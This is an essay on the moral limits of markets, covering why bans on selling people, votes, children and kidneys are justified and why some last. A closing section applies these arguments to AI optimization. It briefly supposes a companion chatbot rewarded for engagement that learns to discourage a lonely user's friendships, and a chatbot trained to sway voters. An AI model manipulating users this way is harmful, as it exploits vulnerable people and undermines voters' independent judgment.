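3. Treating these goods that way degrades them.

Therefore nobody should buy or sell them, however fair the terms.

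The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed the idea that goods differ in how people should value them as well as how much. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, she argues that liberals who care about freedom and accept that there are many kinds of value should place stricter limits on markets. In a passage on surrogacy that Sandel quotes, she argues that pregnancy, as societies rightly practice it, encourages a bond between the woman and the child. A surrogacy contract requires the woman to suppress that bond, so it turns her work against its proper purpose.

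Corruption arguments rest on the claim that money cannot measure everything without loss. Sandel illustrates this with a story about St. Anne's, then a women's college at Oxford, in the 1970s. Older faculty members opposed overnight male guests on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so. Instead, they complained about the expense of hot water and worn mattresses. The college decided to let each student have up to three guests a week, at fifty pence a night. The next day, The Guardian ran the headline "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night."

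The argument can also change which sales look worst. Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia, sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965, some of them born to women who had come to him for illegal abortions. Sandel thinks commercial surrogacy is in one way worse than this black market, because surrogacy brokers recruit women to become pregnant for money, while Hicks found homes for babies whose mothers were already pregnant.

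It is harder to say how a sale degrades a kidney because, as Sandel concedes, a bought kidney still works, whereas a hired friend is not a real friend. He describes two objections to sales. One is that removing an organ violates the sanctity of the body, which would rule out donation as well. The other is that payment encourages us to see our bodies as spare parts, which would rule out sales but allow gifts and kidney exchanges. Only the second supports the present law. Somin adds that it is odd to worry about a donor who would be paid once when surgeons and hospitals earn money from transplants repeatedly, apparently without corrupting anyone.

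In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski challenge the corruption argument more broadly. They argue that the meaning of money is set by culture and can change. Among the Merina of Madagascar, they report, a husband is expected to pay his wife after sex, and it is disrespectful not to. They think a culture should give up its view of money if that view is harmful, and they see no reason to let kidney patients die to preserve a convention about what counts as respect.

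Other philosophers have defended versions of the argument that do not depend on what money symbolizes. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism varies and matters less than the benefits of a market, but argues that some sales involve a wrong attitude toward the thing sold. A father who trades his daughter for a car treats her as worth a car, even if his neighbors consider a car the most respectful gift. Jonker reports the philosopher Booth's related view that anyone who accepts a market price accepts a comparison between the good and everything else at that price. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* defends objections to markets whose message causes or involves some further wrong. For example, published prices that ranked babies by race could harm the children with the lowest prices.

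These replies are more convincing about selling children than about selling kidneys. It is hard to imagine a parent who sells a child and still regards the child as a parent should. But a woman who sells a kidney to pay for her mother's surgery may respect her own body as much as any donor does.

### Satz's four tests

Satz also doubts that corruption explains much. She points out in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that its price expresses its worth. Paying someone to write a wedding toast may be tasteless, but that is no reason to ban it. Brennan and Jaworski read her as objecting to what markets symbolize, which Taylor (2020), in *Satz and Semiotics*, calls a misunderstanding of her whole project. Her concern is with how markets affect people's standing:

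1. Citizens of a democracy need to be able to deal with one another as equals, without having to beg or push others around.
2. Some markets destroy the conditions for this.
3. Giving the losers money afterward can't always repair the damage, just as cash can't make up for a childhood without school.

Therefore the government should regulate such markets, and ban those that regulation can't fix.

Debra Satz's chapter *Noxious Markets* gives four tests for whether a market is noxious. The first two concern the condition of the people in the market, and the other two concern its results.

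| Test | A market does badly on it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | People lack important information, or someone else makes the deal for them | Parents send a child to work |
| Vulnerability | Someone is so poor or needy that he would accept almost any terms | A destitute man sells his property for a fraction of its value |
| Extreme harm to individuals | It leaves people without a basic minimum of well-being or control over their lives | Grain prices rise until the poor starve |
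| Extreme harm to society | It makes people servile or undermines democratic government | Citizens sell their votes |

A market can be noxious because it does very badly on one test or fairly badly on several, even if what it sells isn't sacred. Satz counts the trade in diamonds that funded civil wars as noxious, and finds some of the same faults in the trade in credit derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis.

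Satz's most revealing case is Baldev, a bonded plowman in India who paid off his debt after a relative left his family some money. Two years later he asked his old landlord to take him back, because he worried constantly about illness and failed crops and no longer got food every day. He was probably happier in bondage, so an economist who counts only satisfied preferences would have trouble objecting to it. Satz objects because a democracy needs citizens who see themselves as having rights, and bondage had taught Baldev to leave decisions to someone else.

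Satz's tests do not include a cutoff for when weak agency or vulnerability makes a market noxious. *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2014), a paper in a student philosophy journal, asks for one. This is a fair complaint, since almost every buyer lacks some information and many sellers are poor. Satz can answer that her tests are mainly a guide to remedies. The government can give people the information they lack, and if they are poor, it can raise their incomes or offer an alternative. A ban is for cases where no such remedy would preserve equality, though this answer still leaves a good deal to judgment.

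She considers an open market in kidneys morally unacceptable because it does badly on all four tests. If the government were the only buyer and gave out kidneys by medical need, rich patients would lose their advantage, but she thinks the sellers would still be vulnerable. She finds little wrong with paying people now for a kidney that surgeons would remove after their death, which American law also forbids. She believes people object to kidney sales more because of inequality than because of any view about what body parts mean. The survey by Elias and colleagues supports her, because its respondents cared more about whether patients paid than about how much donors received.

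### Money and political power

Walzer's argument in *Spheres of Justice* is about what rich people can do with their money more than about poor sellers:

1. A society understands its goods in different ways, and each understanding implies its own way of sharing them out, such as medicine by need and public office by ability.
2. When money can buy every kind of good, the rich can dominate everyone else in every part of life.
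3. Citizens should gain political power by persuading one another.

Therefore money should not buy votes, offices or officials' decisions.

Walzer can accept large differences in wealth as long as money buys only what belongs in the market. He wants to stop an advantage in one sphere of life from turning into an advantage in all of them.

Walzer's first premise depends on what people already believe. Sandel warns that an argument based on a society's shared understandings can no longer be used to criticize once those understandings change. If people came to see votes as property, Walzer would have trouble explaining why they were wrong. A better reason to keep money away from political power, and one that doesn't depend on shared understandings, is that voters and jurors make decisions for strangers. As Somin notes, those strangers can't protect themselves by refusing to deal with them. They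 are bound by a law even if they object to it, whereas someone who dislikes the price of a yacht can decline to buy it.

Money also reaches politics by legal routes, which makes the ban on vote buying look arbitrary. Sandel describes a ballot measure in Washington State that would have legalized casino gambling and paid 10 percent of the profits to people who voted in the election. When a candidate in Kentucky promised to cut his own salary if he won, his opponent called this an illegal inducement, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that it was not a bribe. Sandel asks why selling a vote for $500 is worse than voting for a $500 tax cut. The difference can't be that the tax cut comes from public funds or that the politician might not deliver it. Nor can it be that the promise is public, since an open market in votes would be public too. He concludes that if democracy is only a way of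 adding up what people want, there is no good reason to ban vote sales. His preferred reason for the ban, given in *The moral limits of markets* (2012), is that a vote is a public responsibility and not private property.

He overlooks the most important difference, which is that people get a tax cut however they voted. The casino offer was similar, because voters who opposed the measure would have collected too. Campaign donations and lobbying are harder to distinguish from bribes, since they let the rich influence decisions. But if that influence is wrong, that is a reason to limit donations, not to let the rich buy votes as well.

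### May people do for money whatever they may do for free?

Brennan and Jaworski's central thesis is that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. This concerns what people may sell and leaves open how strictly markets should be regulated, so a socialist who wanted strict control of every market could accept it. In *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free*, they also accept what they call incidental limits. For example, nobody should sell a baseball bat to a man in a murderous rage, even though bats are the kind of thing people may sell.

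Brennan and Jaworski also explain how to prove them wrong. A critic must find something that people may give away but not sell, and show that no redesign of the market would remove the objection. *If you can do it for free* (Brennan and Jaworski 2020) makes a more careful claim, holding only that there is some "realistic and plausible" way to structure a permissible market.

Kidney sales are Brennan and Jaworski's best case. A government could be the only buyer, insure sellers for life, allocate the kidneys by need and forbid lenders from accepting a kidney as security. Most sellers would probably still be poor, and payment might discourage some free donors. But poor people also do most of the dangerous jobs, and a program that lost some donors could still produce more kidneys overall. Anyone who still objected would have to hold that payment is degrading in itself, and Brennan and Jaworski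 have a good answer to that. Even so, not every country should necessarily legalize kidney sales. Satz points out that regulators in poorer countries are often weak and short of money, so the resulting market might be one that Brennan and Jaworski would condemn too.

Votes are a harder case for Brennan and Jaworski. People may vote as a friend asks, and the two repeat Brennan's earlier defense of paying people to vote for the common good. Somin, who agrees with most of their book, rejects this part because nearly all real vote buyers want to advance their own interests. A law that allowed only good vote buying would need an official definition of a good reason to vote, and Somin doesn't trust any government to write one fairly. He adds that the same argument would let people bribe jurors to reach the right verdict. A government could pay everyone the same amount to turn out, but that would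 buy attendance, not votes. If a permissible market has to be realistic, votes are a counterexample to their thesis.

*Markets in Everything?*, a 2017 podcast with the philosophers Brennan and Jaworski, lists children among the things their thesis would let people buy and sell. A birth mother may place her child for adoption without payment, so the critic's first condition holds. If the government paid every such mother the same amount, and a judge chose the family without regard to wealth, children would no longer have different prices and rich couples couldn't outbid poor ones. But the payment would still give a poor mother a reason to part with a child she would otherwise keep, and the child would have no say. The government could remove that reason by paying her whether or not she kept the child, but the payment would then be a benefit rather than a purchase. Brennan and Jaworski could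 reply that some mothers would choose adoption anyway and that paying them does no harm, but no judge could reliably tell which mothers those were.

### Which arguments cover which bans

Some of the arguments apply to nearly every ban, but none fully justifies them all.

| What people would sell | Exploitation | Corruption | Equal standing | Money and political power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Partly, since a rich volunteer could also become a slave | Yes, though giving a slave away is just as wrong | Yes | Partly, since the owner rules one person and not the public |
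| A vote | Partly, since the poor would sell first but everyone would suffer | Yes, if voting is a public duty | Yes | Yes |
| A child | Partly, since some mothers are not poor | Yes | Partly, if prices rank children | No |
| Plasma | Partly, since many sellers need the cash | Weakly, since the body replaces it | Weakly | No |
| A kidney | Partly, since most sellers would be poor | Disputed | Mainly if patients' wealth decides who gets one | No |

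The exploitation argument is relevant to every ban but never enough by itself, because it depends on who the seller is. The corruption argument comes closest to covering every ban, but only because "corruption" refers to a different claim in each case. Sandel accepts this and says the argument has to be made separately for each good. For example, a claim about parental love does not support a ban on selling plasma.

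Good regulation would answer most of the exploitation argument. Higher payments, independent advice and a waiting period would help sellers who lacked money or information, though the poor would still be the most likely to sell unless society became less unequal. Regulation could also address many of Satz's concerns about kidneys by insuring sellers and allocating kidneys without regard to patients' wealth.

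Making these markets fairer would not make it acceptable to sell a vote. Satz (2023) argues in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* that a vote market would be objectionable even if everyone in it were well informed and equally powerful, because voters do not fully own their votes as individuals. Fairness would not solve the problem with permanent servitude either, since fair pay doesn't restore a worker's right to leave. The corruption argument would also remain, and it is most convincing about children.

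The ban on kidney sales therefore has the weakest moral support of the four bans, and it probably leads to the most deaths. Its defenders can still argue that a government would run the market less well than advocates of legal sales imagine. Many sellers in Iran's legal market regretted the sale, which is some evidence for this argument.

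## What the lasting bans have in common

Good arguments don't guarantee that a ban will last. The case against selling kidneys is weaker than the case against selling votes, yet almost every country forbids both. Medieval theologians worked out detailed objections to interest, but lenders now charge it almost everywhere. The histories of these bans suggest seven other things that might help a ban last.

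### Seven conditions for survival

1. A breach is easy to recognize. An inspector can spot one without knowing what the parties agreed in private.
2. Nobody can enforce the bargain. Someone who pays and gets nothing has no way to collect.
3. People can lawfully get the same good without buying it, usually as a gift.
4. Demand has another outlet, such as a substitute or an import.
5. Organized groups defend the ban.
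6. Other countries have the same ban.
7. Many people support the ban however great the benefits of lifting it.

Courts refuse to enforce any illegal deal, so the condition about enforcement matters only for trades that need enforcing. A drinker and a smuggler can exchange money for a bottle on the spot without needing a judge, but a slave owner needs the police whenever an enslaved person runs away.

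*Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes a questionnaire psychologists use to test whether people oppose an act regardless of its benefits. Respondents can say that they don't oppose the act, that they would accept it for a large enough benefit, or that they would not accept it "no matter how great the benefits." About a third of the Northwestern University students who took it gave the last answer about abortion.

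The table below covers nine bans. The plasma row is about Europe's rule against financial inducements, and the life insurance row combines the French ban with the disapproval of American clergymen. The scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably score several rows differently.

| Ban on selling | Easy to recognize | Nobody can enforce the deal | Lawful without sale | Other outlet | Organized defenders | Agreement abroad | Conviction |
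|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | | | |
| People | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Votes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Children | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidneys | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Plasma | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Gave way** | | | | | | | |
| Loans at interest | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
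| Life insurance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Alcohol | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Sports bets | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Agreement among countries best distinguishes the bans that lasted from those that didn't. Smugglers could bring in whiskey from countries where it was legal, and foreign websites took Americans' bets, while a patient can legally buy a kidney almost nowhere. But countries also copy bans that seem to work, so a ban may be widespread partly because it lasted. A ban can also last without agreement abroad. Britain kept its ban on the slave trade for decades while other countries' ships continued the trade. Foreign law hardly matters for vote selling, since a candidate can't use votes cast abroad. And Europe's plasma rule survives partly because other countries disagree with it and sell Europe the plasma it lacks.

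Another explanation is that the deals can't be enforced in court. This explains much of why the bans on slavery and vote selling lasted, and some of why the ban on selling children did, because a birth mother can take the money and change her mind. But the ban on paying plasma donors has lasted even though a donor can be paid on the spot, and the ban on life insurance fell even though a policy is worth little if a widow can't sue on it.

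Lasting bans more often leave people a lawful way to get the good without buying it, but the Church's ban on usury, which didn't last, also allowed interest-free loans. Those loans did little for merchants, who needed much more credit than anyone would lend them without interest. Unpaid donors supply enough blood for transfusions but far too few kidneys, and the bans on paying for either have survived.

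Every ban in the table left some other outlet for demand, so the existence of an outlet can't explain which bans lasted. How closely the outlet resembles what the law forbade may matter more. Employers can hire workers, but those workers can quit. Kidney exchange produces transplants without letting rich patients outbid poor ones. Most of the failed bans left very close substitutes. Plasma is again the exception, because Europe's imports come from donors who were paid.

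Having organized defenders doesn't distinguish the bans that lasted from those that failed. Moral conviction distinguishes them only weakly, since the medieval Church condemned interest as firmly as abolitionists condemned slavery. Breaches of the failed bans were, if anything, easier to recognize, since a bottle of whiskey is easier to identify than a bribe or a paid-for kidney. Being able to recognize a breach helps the police, but it doesn't make voters want the law enforced.

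### How little nine cases can prove

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and there are only nine cases. Agreement abroad matches the outcome in eight of the nine, or seven if the medieval ban on interest counts as international. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a meaningless condition could match as many cases by chance.

Suppose someone scored the nine cases by tossing a coin for each. Of the 512 possible results, 46 would match the outcome in at least seven cases, a chance of 9 percent. With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one would do that well is

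1 − (1 − 46/512)⁷ ≈ 0.48

or about an even bet. If the standard is eight matches, the chance is still 13 percent. The real position is worse, because the scores above come from someone who already knew which bans had lasted.

The division into lasting and failed bans is also provisional. England first permitted interest by law in 1545, 366 years after the Third Lateran Council's decree against usury. An observer in 1400 would have counted the ban on interest among the lasting ones. The American ban on selling organs is only 42 years old.

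### Why hired killers are rare and drug dealers are not

A ban can remain law while people ignore it. In *Moral Economics* (2026), Roth asks why this happens to some bans and not others. He argues that hired killing is rare because the victim objects, whereas drugs are easy to buy because both sides want the sale. According to SIEPR, people in black markets typically don't see themselves as victims.

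That is surely part of the answer, but the two trades differ in other ways. A heroin user may buy from the same dealer every week, so each has a reason to treat the other fairly. Someone looking for a killer usually wants to hire one only once, can't safely ask around, and has no remedy if the killer takes the money and disappears. Hired killing has both a victim and a bargain that nobody can enforce, and we can't tell from this comparison which matters more.

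Kidney sales are closer to drug sales, since both sides agree to them. Many sellers later feel cheated, so we would expect complaints, but sellers as well as buyers can go to prison under American law. In The New Bazaar, Roth makes a similar point about sex work. He favors the economist Petra Persson's proposal to license voluntary sex workers and make it a crime to buy sex from anyone else. A licensed worker could report a threat to the police without confessing to a crime. Sweden already punishes only the customers, but sex workers' representatives said this makes customers hurry through the first conversation, when a woman on the street tries to judge whether a man is dangerous.

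Roth concludes that bans, like markets, need social support. He also thinks that people can't have a moral duty to do the impossible, and that no government has eliminated heroin. Someone who considers the drug purely evil still has to decide what to do about the addicts.

### Majorities that would lift the ban

In *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) tested whether bans follow public opinion, as one might expect if bans need social support. They surveyed about 500 people in each of Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. Each person read three stories about dealings between people in a rich country and Maria, a married mother in the Philippines.

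In the surrogacy story, Maria's husband is out of work, and she carries a child for a married couple, James and Erica, in exchange for the average yearly income in the Philippines. Erica could have the child herself but doesn't want pregnancy to interrupt her modeling career. In the global kidney exchange story, James is again married to Erica, and he and Maria's husband both need kidneys. Each wife gives a kidney to the other's husband, and James's insurer saves enough money to pay for the Filipino couple's surgery. In the prostitution story, James is unmarried and regularly pays Maria for sex.

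Majorities in all four countries thought the surrogacy and the kidney exchange should be legal. Three-quarters or more favored the kidney exchange, whether or not it was legal where they lived, and the Cato Institute puts support for surrogacy above 60 percent in every country. Yet Germany and Spain banned surrogacy, German law essentially ruled out kidney exchange, and Spanish rules kept citizens of poor countries out of it. The countries disagreed about prostitution. Most Germans wanted it to stay legal, Spaniards split about evenly, and most Americans and Filipinos wanted it to stay illegal.

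Opinion and law were still related. People who lived where surrogacy was legal were 19 percentage points more likely to support it, after allowing for differences such as age, income and religion. The gap for kidney exchange was 11 points. Opinion may shape the law, but people may also come to accept whatever their law allows.

Roth and Wang considered two ways in which a minority view might have become law. The first is that opponents might care more than supporters, but in three countries supporters of kidney exchange felt more strongly than opponents. In the United States, 83 percent of supporters felt strongly, compared with 61 percent of opponents. The second is that the bans might date from a time when most people wanted them. If so, younger people should have been more favorable to the banned transactions than older people. They weren't, though opinion could have shifted equally at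 every age. Roth and Wang suggest looking at organized groups with professional or religious interests.

Roth's experience supports this, though he is not neutral, because he promotes global kidney exchange. After he gave a talk in Geneva, the World Health Organization's director of transplantation objected to an exchange that had given a Filipino man an American kidney. Roth replied that the man would otherwise have died. By Roth's account, the director answered, "He should be dead," because the man's care was a matter for the Philippine health system. Roth thinks many surgeons disagree with the director but find it hard to contradict senior colleagues. He helped lead a working group at a conference in Cairo that endorsed exchanges across borders. The group's first paper will list 106 authors, partly to show those surgeons that others share their view.

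Surrogacy law has moved in opposite directions in countries where most people favored surrogacy. Every American surrogacy statute since the mid-1990s has permitted the practice, according to *Not Just Surrogacy*. Solicitors Journal's *The global push to ban surrogacy* describes an alliance of religious conservatives and feminists that has won tighter restrictions in Europe. Organized defenders may therefore decide what happens to a particular ban, though having them doesn't distinguish lasting bans from failed ones.

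Survey majorities also depend on the question. *The Logical End of ‘Reproductive Freedom’*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, reports that only one in four Americans called paid surrogacy a legitimate freedom that should be "widely available." Some of the rest wanted only stronger safeguards. The University of Birmingham's *Public acceptance of adoption and surrogacy methods increases if parents are infertile* reports that 63 to 65 percent of Britons supported a surrogacy policy for fertile couples, and 87 to 90 percent supported one when one partner was infertile.

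Roth and Wang don't seem to have chosen stories that would reduce opposition. Besides the fertile couple, every story paired rich people with a poor woman, which normally increases it. Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026), in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, asked 1,073 Americans and Europeans about five trades, including kidney sales and surrogacy. People were 7.3 percentage points more willing to prevent the deal when the buyer earned about $101,000 and the seller $33,000 than when both earned about $101,000. Opposition rose only modestly when both were poor.

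### Taboo trade-offs

People can dislike anyone who proposes weighing up a change, even if they might accept the change itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for setting a sacred value, such as a child's life, against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked 127 students recruited from campus political groups about 14 purchases. Five were ordinary, such as food or a house, and nine were illegal or contested, including votes, transplant organs, adoption rights for orphans and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence.

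On a seven-point scale, the contested purchases drew average outrage of 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were angry, but libertarians were barely annoyed. Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students to help fight an imaginary ballot measure that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just read the list of purchases, perhaps to make up for having thought about such sales. The comparison included only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, so the results for those groups are rough.

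A second experiment asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator named Robert. In one version, he could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. In another, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Tetlock calls a choice between two lives a tragic trade-off. The numbers show average outrage at Robert, from 1 to 7:

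| What Robert chose | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People were angrier at Robert when he thought hard about the money, even if he then saved Johnny. When he had to choose between two boys, thinking hard made him look better.

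Politicians seem to face the same problem. *Tetlock and Taboo*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes a study in which students judged politicians who explained their positions on abortion. The more fully a politician acknowledged the other side's case, the less his own side trusted him, and he gained almost nothing from his opponents. A legislator who said she had weighed the deaths of kidney patients against the dignity of the body might do worse than one who never raised the subject. That would protect an existing ban whatever most voters privately thought of it.

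Offering money for something people hold sacred can make them more opposed to a deal. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of a possible nuclear deal with Iran. Among people who considered Iran's nuclear program sacred, adding a $40 billion payment to Iran lowered support for the deal and increased anger.

But sacred values can give way when someone describes the choice differently. Tetlock told firm opponents of organ markets that sales would be allowed only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor patients would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell out of poverty. Iliev and colleagues report that 40 percent then changed their minds. Caplan, describing what appears to be the same research, stresses the 60 percent who didn't.

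Relabeling may explain some of this, since a choice between a life and money was now described as a choice between a life and a principle. But the new description also changed the proposal by adding help for the poor, which answers a real objection, and it is reasonable to drop an objection once it has been met. The 60 percent who still objected are more puzzling, unless they doubted the promises would be kept or had an objection they hadn't mentioned.

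Relabeling alone has limits. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, found that churches and drug companies could calm people's anger at commercial tactics by describing the tactics in terms of care for the community, but this worked less well when people were alert to the organization's motives. A bill declaring that $50,000 for a kidney is not "valuable consideration" might meet the same suspicion if opponents drew attention to it.

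Participants in most of these experiments had nothing to lose. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (2017) that people must defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody can make unlimited sacrifices for every cause. The kidney ban fits this view poorly, because it is still law even though thousands of lives a year are at stake.

### Inertia and scattered losers

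Perhaps the ban on selling kidneys survives because it barely harms most of the people who could repeal it. Semrau (2014), in *Kidneys Save Lives*, observes that the ban had few drawbacks in 1984, when transplants were uncommon and people expected donors to supply enough organs. The drawbacks grew later, as better drugs let more patients benefit from transplants. By then the law was in place, and changing it would have taken a majority willing to spend time on an unpleasant subject.

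Roth says about 130,000 Americans develop kidney failure each year, or roughly one in 2,600. They are ill, and they leave the waiting list when they get a kidney or die, so any campaign keeps losing members. Other voters have little at stake. If paying donors led to 19,000 more transplants a year and each eventually saved $150,000 in medical costs, each of some 150 million taxpayers would save about $19, before the cost of the payments. Hild and Schmidhäuser cite an estimate that the ban costs $46 billion a year, so most of the loss presumably falls on patients and their families.

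Inertia alone can't explain why these bans lasted, because some governments have strengthened them. India, Pakistan and the Philippines all tightened their rules on kidney sales after 1990, and Italy extended its surrogacy ban in 2024. When Congress reopened the organ law in 2007, the House voted 422 to 0 to protect kidney exchange, and nobody used the occasion to legalize payment. Lawmakers seem more likely to have had a settled preference for the ban, or to have wanted to avoid the subject, than to have forgotten about it.

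The other cases fit well with the idea that bans last when the people who lose from them are scattered. The bans that fell had rich, organized opponents, whereas couples who want to adopt are scattered. Plasma companies are organized, and Alberta has repealed its ban on paying donors, while Ontario's ban has a large exception. Vote buying fits less well, because the buyers were often the politicians who wrote the laws. But a candidate who buys votes forces his rival to buy them too, so both can save money if a ban works.

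Slavery remains the exception, because the planters were rich and organized and lost anyway.

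## Whether the moral reasons apply to AI optimization

AI optimization doesn't have to involve a sale, so the bans on selling votes and children can support a ban on it only if the objections to those sales don't depend on money changing hands. The exploitation argument mostly depends on payment, while Walzer's argument about separate spheres depends on it much less.

### Prices and proxies

A price and a proxy can both replace several kinds of value with one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI and argues that anyone who ranks all outcomes on one scale must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting rankings, or leave some values out.

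Developers can put off the problem by keeping several scores. Suppose a care home uses an AI system to plan its nurses' rounds, and the system finds three possible plans:

| Plan | Falls per month | Minutes of conversation per resident per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 25 |

Plan C is worse than plan B on both counts, so the system can discard it without comparing falls with conversation. It can't choose between A and B that way. The developers might give each plan a score of

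minutes − w × falls

where w is the number of minutes they count as equal to one fall. Plan B wins if w is below 10, and plan A wins if it is above 10. Keeping separate scores only delayed the choice of w. As *The Specification Trap* puts it, such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it."

Once the developers choose w, a fall has a price in minutes of conversation, which is commodification in Radin's broad sense.

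A human manager would also have to choose, and if she picked plan A, she would be treating a fall as worth at least ten minutes. But she could make an exception for a resident who would rather risk falling than sit alone, while a system with a fixed w treats everyone alike. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that ordinary software can't recognize hard choices either, and people have long been content to let it make decisions. But people may put up with more than they should. Chang's rule would still let the home keep its system, so the worry about a single scale doesn't by itself require a ban.

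Other features of a sale have no counterpart in optimization. When a hospital uses a system trained to make as many correct diagnoses as possible, a patient gives up nothing comparable to a seller's kidney, and she may live longer. A system can also score well on a proxy without giving people what they want. A better target would reduce that problem, so the problem is a reason to regulate targets.

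### Exploitation without a seller

The exploitation argument concerns people who sell because they are desperate, and few people watch videos out of desperation. But some AI users are vulnerable. A lonely widower, for example, may have only a chatbot to talk to in the evening. If its developer rewards it for longer conversations, it may learn to discourage him from making friends. The developer could remove that danger by rewarding something else. A ban on companion chatbots would also remove it, but would leave him as lonely as before, just as a ban on kidney sales leaves a poor seller poor.

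Satz's test of weak agency applies more widely, because few users know what a system maximizes. An adult can read a disclosure and switch the system off, but a six-year-old can't do much with one. Her parents also choose her apps, much as adults arrange an adoption to which the child is not a party. The exploitation argument is therefore most convincing against systems that maximize the time children spend on them.

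Optimization can also hurt people who decline it, as child labor did in Satz's example. Suppose a school admits the 100 applicants with the highest test scores, and most families buy AI tutors trained to maximize those scores. The school still has only 100 places, so if the extra drilling teaches nothing else useful, the families gain nothing as a group. But a child whose parents refuse to join in will probably lose her place. A ban on training AI tutors to maximize test scores could help everyone, at least until parents hired human tutors to do the same thing.

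### Care that aims at a score

Sandel's corruption argument works best for goods that consist partly of another person's attitude, such as friendship. A chatbot trained to maximize approval ratings is no more a real friend than a hired companion is. But hiring a companion is legal, and if the argument doesn't justify banning that, it can't easily justify banning artificial companions. It does support a rule against passing off a chatbot as a person who cares.

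Childhood is a harder case. A child needs adults who love her, and a robot that maximizes her measured sleep and calm can't love her. But parents who use the robot for an hour haven't given up their child the way parents who sell a child have. The objection gets stronger as the hours increase, so it is hard to say where a ban should begin.

The corruption argument gives more support to disapproving of votes guided by AI than to banning them. If citizens have a duty to judge for themselves, a woman who votes as a chatbot recommends has neglected it. But she would neglect it equally by copying her husband's choices, which is legal.

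People seem to care where a judgment comes from. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed the source correctly less than 75 percent of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed it came from AI, whether or not it did. Yet they had no overall preference for the human answers, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favored the models'. Someone who receives an apology has good reason to care who wrote it, but it is harder to see why an argument's soundness should depend on its source. At least part of the reaction against judgments attributed to AI therefore looks like prejudice.

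### Equal citizens and the people who set the target

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that egalitarian principles apply to AI where it shapes the basic institutions of society. The systems used there must have an adequate public justification and support citizens' rights. A system could meet these conditions, so they lead more naturally to standards and inspections than to a ban.

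In elections, equality is at risk mainly because one developer can choose the optimization target of an AI that many voters use. Suppose a million people vote in a race between two candidates, 30 percent of them consult the same chatbot, and it persuades 4 percent of that group to switch to the candidate its owner prefers. That moves 12,000 votes and changes the margin by 24,000, or 2.4 percentage points. If the same people had consulted thousands of different friends, the friends' biases would have partly canceled out.

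This resembles the main objection to vote buying, because people who never used the chatbot must also live under the winner. But the objection is to what the chatbot is trained to do, and one trained to answer questions accurately about both candidates would not raise it. A developer who trained one to win votes could point out that campaigns already pay canvassers to do that, and that a persuaded voter, unlike a bribed one, may have changed her mind for good reasons. The better reply to the developer is that voters can recognize a canvasser but may mistake the chatbot for a neutral adviser.

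Courts also make decisions that bind people who have not agreed to them. Suppose a judge relies on a system trained to predict who will reoffend, and its developers measure reoffending by arrests. In each of two neighborhoods, 100 of 1,000 released prisoners commit new crimes. Police arrest 40 of the 100 in the neighborhood they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. The recorded rates are therefore 4 and 2 percent, and the system predicts that people from the first neighborhood are twice as likely to reoffend, although the true rate in both is 10 percent.

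Better data could correct that error, but it wouldn't settle whether a court may hold someone longer because of what similar people did. The objection to doing so also applies to a human judge who relies on the same prediction, so it supports limiting predictions in sentencing whether or not the court uses AI.

### Standards from the wrong sphere

Walzer applied his argument to more than money. He also thought family ties shouldn't earn anyone a diploma, because each social good has its own standards. *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022) extends this to machine learning. A program searches for whatever predicts its target, so it can use a fact from one sphere to decide an outcome in another. If people who pay rent late miss more court dates, a system built to maximize court attendance may recommend jailing defendants because they are poor,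 so money affects their liberty even though no one paid a bribe.

The intruding standard can come from somewhere other than the market. A hospital that trains a system to minimize the length of patients' stays applies a factory's idea of efficiency, and might do so even if it charged nobody. *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) discusses critics who see technology companies' work in medicine as the market invading a sphere that should be free of it. As its title suggests, a division into two opposed worlds is too simple to describe what goes wrong.

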